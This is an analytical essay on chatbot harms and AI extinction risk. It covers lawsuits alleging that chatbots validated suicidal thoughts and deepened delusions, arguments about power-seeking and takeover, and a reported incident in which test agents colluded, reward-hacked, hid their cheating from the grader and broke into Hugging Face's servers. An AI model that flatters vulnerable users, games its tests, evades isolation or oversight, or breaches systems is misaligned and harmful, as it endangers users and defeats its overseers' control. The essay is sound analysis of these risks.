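Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, another plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

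It is unclear in these cases whether the illness or the conversations came first. The man with bipolar disorder was already ill, and Soelberg's own estate described the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly built up as one he was "more than ready to believe". The chatbot could still have made an existing delusion stronger or more dangerous, but the chat logs alone can't show how much difference it made.

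### Failure in a suicidal crisis

Megan Garcia brought the first widely known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after developing a close relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the company failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship that led her son to withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She later told Congress that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (quoted in CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

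In May 2025 the court allowed Garcia to pursue her claims that the chatbot's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users, but it had not yet considered whether those claims were true. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court also left open whether a chatbot counts as a "product". If it doesn't, the law on defective products may not apply.

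In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The defendants also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* noted that the settlements still needed the courts' approval, and the parties kept the terms private. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so a settlement is weak evidence about what happened.

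Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

The other leading case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent on it. His parents also allege that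 its replies validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes the company's reply to the lawsuit, which blamed Adam's misuse of the chatbot and pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI claims he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT the way its makers had programmed it to work.

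Both accounts could be partly true. Adam may have been suicidal for years, and ChatGPT may still have made his death more likely. The chat logs that OpenAI cites are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's reading of them.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases. (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported 12.) Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it does not decide who is right. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of these cases in detail when they asked for coordination. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors.

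New lawsuits were still being filed in October 2026, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is correct, OpenAI can't easily point to an earlier illness, as it did in Adam Raine's case. But this doesn't prove the chatbot was responsible, since a teenager can hide distress from everyone around him.

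Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They regard some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The main charge depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public, so a court may be able to decide it without ruling on what caused any particular death. The states also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, so the lawsuits cover some of each side's concerns in the wider dispute.

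### Bad decisions on a chatbot's advice

Two lawsuits allege that people were seriously harmed by following ChatGPT's medical advice. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The state lawsuits also allege poor tax advice.

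Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people accept wrong answers whether or not they see a chatbot as a companion, so an impersonal chatbot might have done just as much harm with the same advice. The pastor may be an exception, because he says ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, which may have made the advice more persuasive to him in particular.

Lawsuits can't show whether chatbot advice does more harm than good overall, because they only involve cases that went badly. If ChatGPT persuades someone with chest pain to go to hospital in time, that person has no reason to sue. Chatbot advice should be compared with what people would have done without it. Some would have seen a doctor, while others would have searched the web or done nothing.

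### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known figures on the scale of the problem. The company estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of three kinds of trouble. It also tested its default model, GPT-5, on difficult conversations of each kind before and after an update. The scores below are the percentage of replies that an automated grader judged to meet OpenAI's own standards.

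| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The scores are evidence, independent of any lawsuit, that a widely used chatbot often responded badly to people in serious trouble. They don't show how often this happened in practice, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The company also had a reason to want a large improvement. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

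These small shares represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). If 0.07% of 800 million people showed signs of psychosis or mania, that is 560,000 people in a single week. This figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has made ill.

Some of the 560,000 may not have been ill, because it's hard to detect rare conditions without false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an illness, and a test for it gives the right answer 99% of the time. In a million people, the test will identify 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Its system will miss some real cases too, so the true number could be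 higher or lower.

Even a perfect count would include people who would have been ill anyway. If, for illustration, 0.05% of similar people who never use a chatbot showed the same signs in an average week, that would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 and leave 160,000 unexplained. A rate of 0.07% would account for all of them, and a rate of 0.1% would mean that ChatGPT users showed these signs less often than similar people who never use a chatbot. OpenAI did not give a comparison figure.

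An excess of 160,000 would not show that ChatGPT had made that many people ill, either. If people who are already ill are more likely to use ChatGPT, they will be overrepresented among its users even if it does them no harm. Someone in a manic state, for example, may be awake all night and full of ideas, and a chatbot is always available to discuss them.

The weekly figure can also understate how many people are affected over a year, since different people may show signs in different weeks. But some people will show signs in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 would give far too high a total. Adding the three categories together would also overcount, because one person can show signs of more than one.

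### What would establish causation

A trial like the one by Fang and colleagues is unlikely to show whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. At the rates OpenAI has reported, a group of 981 people would include one or two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and perhaps one with signs of psychosis. A much larger trial would include more such people, but researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to make them worse.

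If an AI company can't give everyone a safer version of its chatbot at once, it could choose at random who gets it first. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group went to hospital in a crisis, using the medical records of those who agreed to take part. They would need records from outside the chat, because a new version might change what people tell the chatbot without changing how they feel.

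A policy change can also create a useful comparison. In autumn 2025, Character.AI said it would stop letting users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. People aged 17 and 18 are alike in most ways, so if 17-year-olds' mental health improved relative to 18-year-olds' after the change, losing access to the chatbots would be a plausible reason. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect harder to detect.

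Such a study could show that a chatbot was harmful, but not that its human-like manner caused the harm. The harm might come from flattery, fluent but false answers, or time lost from sleep and friends. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. Fang and colleagues came close with their two voices, but the engaging voice differed in what it said as well as how it sounded.

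A court has to decide whether a chatbot caused Adam Raine's death, which doesn't follow from evidence that chatbots can cause suicide in general. His chat logs and medical history are likely to matter more to that decision than any controlled trial. The logs could show, for example, whether he was thinking of confiding in his family when a reply discouraged him, as his parents allege. It is much harder to know whether he would have lived if the reply had been different, but a civil court only has to decide whether that is more likely than not.

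## Where the extinction argument says the danger comes from

The lawsuits against chatbot companies concern harms that have already happened, and the two sides disagree about what caused them. Human extinction is a possible future event, so people who fear it have to argue from what AI systems do now to what more capable systems would do later, and each step of that argument is open to challenge.

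### The argument in five premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an influential version of the argument in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticise it. A shorter version goes like this:

1. AI systems will exceed people in the abilities that confer power, such as planning, persuasion and science.
2. The goals of some of these systems may not match ours.
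3. Most such goals would give a system reason to gain resources and to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. People may fail to stop it.
5. The result could be human extinction.

Carlsmith's own version has a deadline of 2070 and adds the premise that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. It ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

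The argument is about AI systems that escape human control. A terrorist who used an obedient system to design a pathogen might also kill a vast number of people, but that danger doesn't depend on premises 2 or 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the terrorist's case "misuse" and the escaped system's case "misalignment", and puts harms that build up across society, with no single culprit, in a third category.

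### Whether AI will surpass people

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who make this argument treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that some differences in intelligence are too big to quibble about. He cites a joke paper that argued no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake can be longer than a person but only a few inches tall, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both. He also cites evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together. In a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor explained about 80% of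 the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

The evidence so far favours Alexander over Pinker. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, as GPT-4 did, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

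Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, who compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the temperature, the environment and the order of the steps all have to be right, and that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. Even a system that reasoned very well about viruses would need experiments to find out which ones worked.

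That might slow an AI system down a great deal, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the system, which could direct experiments itself. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason to expect it to level off just below human ability. He can't show that it will level off above human ability, but AI systems already beat people at many tasks, which makes this the easiest of the five premises to accept.

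### Whether its goals will match ours

AI systems sometimes learn to do something other than what their designers wanted. Thorstad describes a program that earned rewards for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

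A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One program learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such mismatches will occur and that some will go unnoticed, but he objects that the argument depends on a far larger mismatch. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care much too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering everyone to achieve it.

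He also thinks language models are less likely than simple programs to make such mistakes, because they understand a good deal about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that set out to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone tumours to test drugs on. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, and its answer rejected the plan on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

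But a system can know what people want without acting on it. A dangerous system would have good reason to give the same reassuring answer, and Thorstad himself notes that a system trying to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Researchers therefore have to examine what systems do as well as the answers they give. The behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face is relevant, though people disagree about what it shows.

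Defenders of the argument have not always relied much on such evidence. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* examines the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The book's main chapter on misalignment includes an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and a longer story about an imaginary AI called Mink. According to the essay, the chapter contains almost no research showing that current training methods produce alien motives. There is good evidence that AI goals can go wrong, but much less evidence that they will go wrong on the scale the argument requires.

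### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give AI systems reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, a system whose goal is to prove a theorem and one whose goal is to run a hotel could both do more with extra computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Based on this claim, people can worry about a system even if they can't predict its goals.

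Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that the conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The extinction argument needs an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

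The best-known attempt to support instrumental convergence with mathematics came from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect by starting in *s* and always making the best choice. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for merely being in *s*, because power concerns what the agent can do next. E is the average across all the reward schemes the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

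Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward schemes, an agent has at least as much power in a situation with more options, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. They define "most" by taking a reward scheme, shuffling which outcomes get which rewards, and counting how many of the results favour each choice.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the three outcomes. Shutting down earns the 3 in two of them, and entering the room lets the agent get the 3 in the other four. If the room offered nine outcomes instead of two, and all ten rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

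Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks it shows much less than the argument needs. The proof is about agents keeping their options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. An agent might keep its options open in order to save whales. Disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

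Thorstad also proposes a trick he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland has more options than either room in Turner and colleagues' example, so by their theorem most reward schemes would favour going there. If the theorem predicts how real agents behave, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all equivalent, counting options doesn't predict what it will do.

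His last objection is to the shuffling of values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if you swapped the two numbers. But that doesn't mean they only narrowly avoided becoming one, because their upbringing didn't shape their values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of actions creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers, but doesn't make the person any more dangerous. Developers don't assign goals to AI systems at random either.

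These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence for extinction risk, though a defender can partly answer them. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems would seek power over people in ways that matter. One such system might be enough to cause extinction if nobody could stop it. But if most capable systems did not seek power, people could use them to help stop the one that did.

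Soares argues that a system could cause human extinction without hating anyone. If more computers would help it achieve its goal and it didn't care about people, he expects it to remake the world into one where people couldn't live. His argument depends heavily on that indifference, because a system that cared even moderately about human survival would have a reason to hold back. So the larger the mismatch in premise 2, the more worrying premise 3 is.

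### Whether people could stop it

Hiltzik, who thinks people are still in charge of AI systems, adds in the Los Angeles Times that some researchers believe people can control these systems if they bother to. This objection to premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because the premise is only that people may fail, and they could fail by not bothering.

Physical barriers are a more serious problem for the argument. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Xing observes that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies needed to make them.

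Stuxnet also suggests how a barrier might fail, since somebody brought in the USB drive. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a biological virus. He notes that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run.

Soares goes further and says that the AI he fears could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. Xing calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is fine in casual conversation but not as a basis for law. His complaint is fair, because if a system is defined as able to defeat any barrier, pointing to a particular barrier can't count as evidence against the danger.

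Premise 4 is easier to test when researchers ask which abilities a system would need. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for all of these abilities. If a system failed every test, that would be reassuring about that system but not about later ones. A system able to hide its abilities might also fail the tests on purpose.

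### From losing control to extinction

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Vermeer summarises their findings on three possible routes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

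Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was a plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could recover from a few thousand. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

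Ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The team was more worried about an AI that deliberately altered the climate with much more powerful greenhouse gases, which industry can already produce on a large scale. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The AI would have to do this without international monitors noticing.

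To succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps by accident, and says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day kill everyone. Hiltzik wrote that the RAND team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out, which is more dismissive than what Vermeer says.

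Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the study overstates how hard the task would be. Once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked, and past genocides show that a group in control of a population can kill it even with simple technology. If that's right, premise 4 matters more than the choice of weapon. This doesn't show that an AI in control would want everyone dead, but human survival would then depend more on what the AI decided than on any practical obstacle.

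The extinction argument requires AI to carry on without people, which remains a difficulty, as Richards and colleagues argued in 2023. Soares expects robots to do the necessary work once they can build factories and more robots. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot, and nobody yet has robots that reproduce themselves.

### What a probability of extinction means

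Some people who make the extinction argument state a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Others describe the risk without a number. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, says the current path has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in extinction.

An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen. An insurer can give a driver a 5% chance of an accident by counting the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, add that there is no reliable theory to calculate from either. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the chance that an asteroid will end civilisation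 because they have both past observations and the laws of physics.

Suppose someone gives each of the five steps a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the five gives an 8% chance of extinction. At 90% per step the result is 59%, and at 40% it is 1%. People with the same facts can therefore reach very different estimates of extinction risk. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that the steps may also be linked, so simply multiplying guesses can mislead. For example, a system clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

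The numbers people quote often refer to different events, too. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for a much broader event within a single year. He meant that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of related disasters such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

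The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two older forecasts. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 experts and forecasters with good track records gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from the spread that "we are clueless". Some of the gap exists because the first forecast covers a longer period and doesn't require everyone to die. But Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, also calls such estimates wild guesses.

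Vermeer's complaint that every such forecast rests on untestable assumptions is more basic than the problem of how widely the forecasts differ. Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and letting others count how often they were right. A correct forecast of extinction couldn't earn trust this way because nobody would survive to confirm it.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' forecasts, has helped set up a project that partly answers Vermeer, though he did not design it as a reply. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that it forecasts AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. The forecasters are themselves AI systems, and they put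 the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

This approach is useful but can't fully answer Vermeer's objection. A forecaster who is good at predicting the cost of AI-assisted fraud has shown skill at judging familiar kinds of events, and that skill might not carry over to extinction by a superintelligent system, which would be unlike any of them. Still, some of the assumptions are easier to test than others. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are gaining new abilities and whether they resist shutdown in experiments, and forecasters' estimates should change with the results.

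A probability of extinction is most useful when the person giving it defines the event, sets a date, and says what evidence would change the estimate. Without those details, it mainly shows how worried that person is. Even a good estimate wouldn't settle what to do, because people also disagree about how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. Vermeer, for instance, thinks extinction is possible but opposes shutting down AI development.

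### The two concerns compared

None of the five premises is about a user's trust or a machine's feelings. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about rewards and options, and would apply to a system that felt nothing. A dangerous system might well exploit someone's trust, as Larsen imagines, but it could also bribe a person or break into a computer. The extinction argument would therefore be almost unchanged if everyone stopped treating chatbots as friends. A proof that AI could never escape human control would not reduce near-term harms such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

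| | Extinction | Anthropomorphism and misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Future systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals | People who see minds in present systems or rely on them too much, and companies that encourage this |
| Mechanism | A system gains resources, resists correction and takes control | A user accepts a false answer, reveals private information or becomes attached |
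| Who is harmed | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Mainly users and those close to them |
| Who could prevent it | AI developers, and governments acting together | Chatbot companies, regulators and, to some extent, users and their families |
| Kind of evidence available | Theoretical arguments, tests of present systems and expert judgment, with no past case to study | Experiments, company data and court cases, with causation often in dispute |

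## Does talk of rogue AI treat software as a person?

Some critics of anthropomorphism think the fear of extinction is itself anthropomorphic. Steven Pinker has argued for years that stories of AI takeover give machines the psychology of a domineering man, and that nothing about intelligence requires a wish to dominate. If these critics are right, the extinction argument starts from a mistake, before any evidence is considered. In the summer of 2026, both sides were able to test this criticism against a real event.

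### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

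The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events as "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Axios quoted some of his phrases, including "brave comrades", "kamikaze watchers" and an AI "delighted" by its "underground brotherhood". Olson writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that Patel also called the shutdown of agents a form of "death", and compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great.

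OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is much drier. It attributes the incident to reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code during earlier training, which reinforced the habit.

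Many news outlets used the word "rogue". PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) called the agents "the culprit". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objects to the phrase that the editors put in the headline.

Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilization and people who see an ordinary security failure. The two views are less opposed than they sound, because the consequences of an ordinary security failure depend on what the security was containing.

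### What the critics and their opponents disagree about

In the backlash that Axios reported, the neuroscientist Anil Seth accused Patel of confusing a program with a person. Agents follow their code, he said, "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini saw no evil intent and said the systems were solving "the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning that developers had trained them to score well on tests.

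Olson points out that a scientist could describe a viral infection in Patel's style, since it too involves complex interactions and coordination, but nobody would conclude that viruses are loyal to one another. She thinks such language draws attention away from OpenAI: "The danger is real, but the failures were human." In August, Mitchell said of a run of similar incidents, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made those incidents possible.

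Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped research Patel's essay, agrees that the agents aren't human but says it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without using human terms. He compares earlier cheating to students peeking at an answer sheet, and this episode to a whole class breaking into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers. Patel replied to critics that he saw no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when the behaviour was hard to understand without it.

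Casey Newton had answered similar objections in July, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He accepts that AI companies are responsible for their models, but says the companies don't fully control them. He adds that if an AI system is stealing your company's data, you probably won't care whether it is sentient.

Most of these people are not contradicting one another. Olson is mainly denying that the agents had feelings, Mallen is defending talk of their goals, and Mitchell is asking who made the decisions. The quarrel mixes up three claims:

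1. The agents have feelings.
2. People can usefully predict the agents by treating them as pursuing goals.
3. The agents, and not OpenAI, are to blame.

Advice to journalists has also mixed up the first two. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) reports a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", which groups "feel" with "want". But the columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents to a child who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and explains the child's success by pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". The comparison deflates the word "rogue" well, as she intends, but it does so by describing something with a goal.

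### Whether the agents had feelings

The evidence that the agents had feelings comes mostly from their chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. When one agent found the message board, its chain of thought included "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This is weak evidence because language models learn from human writing, and people often write this sort of thing when they discover something exciting, so a model could generate it whether or not it felt anything.

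In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gives two more reasons for caution. Studies have found that models sometimes generate plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction, and are more likely to generate text about AI running amok when a prompt identifies them as AI systems.

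Short quotations can add to the confusion. Olson criticises Patel for reading emotion into the line "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", which sounds as if the agent had a gut feeling that it should give itself up for the others. In the fuller version that Wijk and colleagues reproduce, the "gut" advises against sacrifice, because the agent would throw away its remaining computation budget. The text then gives "continuity and fairness" and the value to other agents as reasons for sacrifice, and only then decides on it.

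Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they used one of OpenAI's models to find the interesting parts. They warn that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and may have made those agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

None of this proves that the agents felt nothing. The logs would look much the same whether or not they felt anything, so they can't support the first claim.

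### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will work as its designer meant it to, which is how you know, without opening up an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

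One of his main examples was a chess computer. You couldn't predict its next move by tracing the electricity in its circuits, and probably not by reading its program either. But if you assume it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, you can be fairly sure it will take a queen you leave undefended.

You can make this assumption without thinking that the computer enjoys winning or is answerable for anything. If a chess-playing robot crushed an opponent's finger, the obvious question would be what its operators had done about safety, even for a player who had correctly predicted all of its moves. So the second claim entails neither the first nor the third.

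Dennett thought that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, the system really does have beliefs and desires, in the ordinary sense of those words. He would not have been satisfied with calling its goals a handy fiction, and someone who insists that software can never want anything has a real disagreement with him. But he also applied the intentional stance to thermostats, so wanting in this sense doesn't require feeling. In 2023 he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass as human.

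One feature of the Hugging Face incident helps to answer the factual question of whether the stance was useful there. Each task required the agent to find a secret string of characters called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, yet the agents spent days on ways to disguise their cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

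To predict any of this, you have to know what the agents took to be true, including what they got wrong. One of Newport's readers made this point in reply to him, saying that the agents probably wouldn't have done much of what they did if they hadn't "believed" that the scorer would look at their methods. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, though an AI model classified the agents and the researchers didn't have time to check its classifications in detail.

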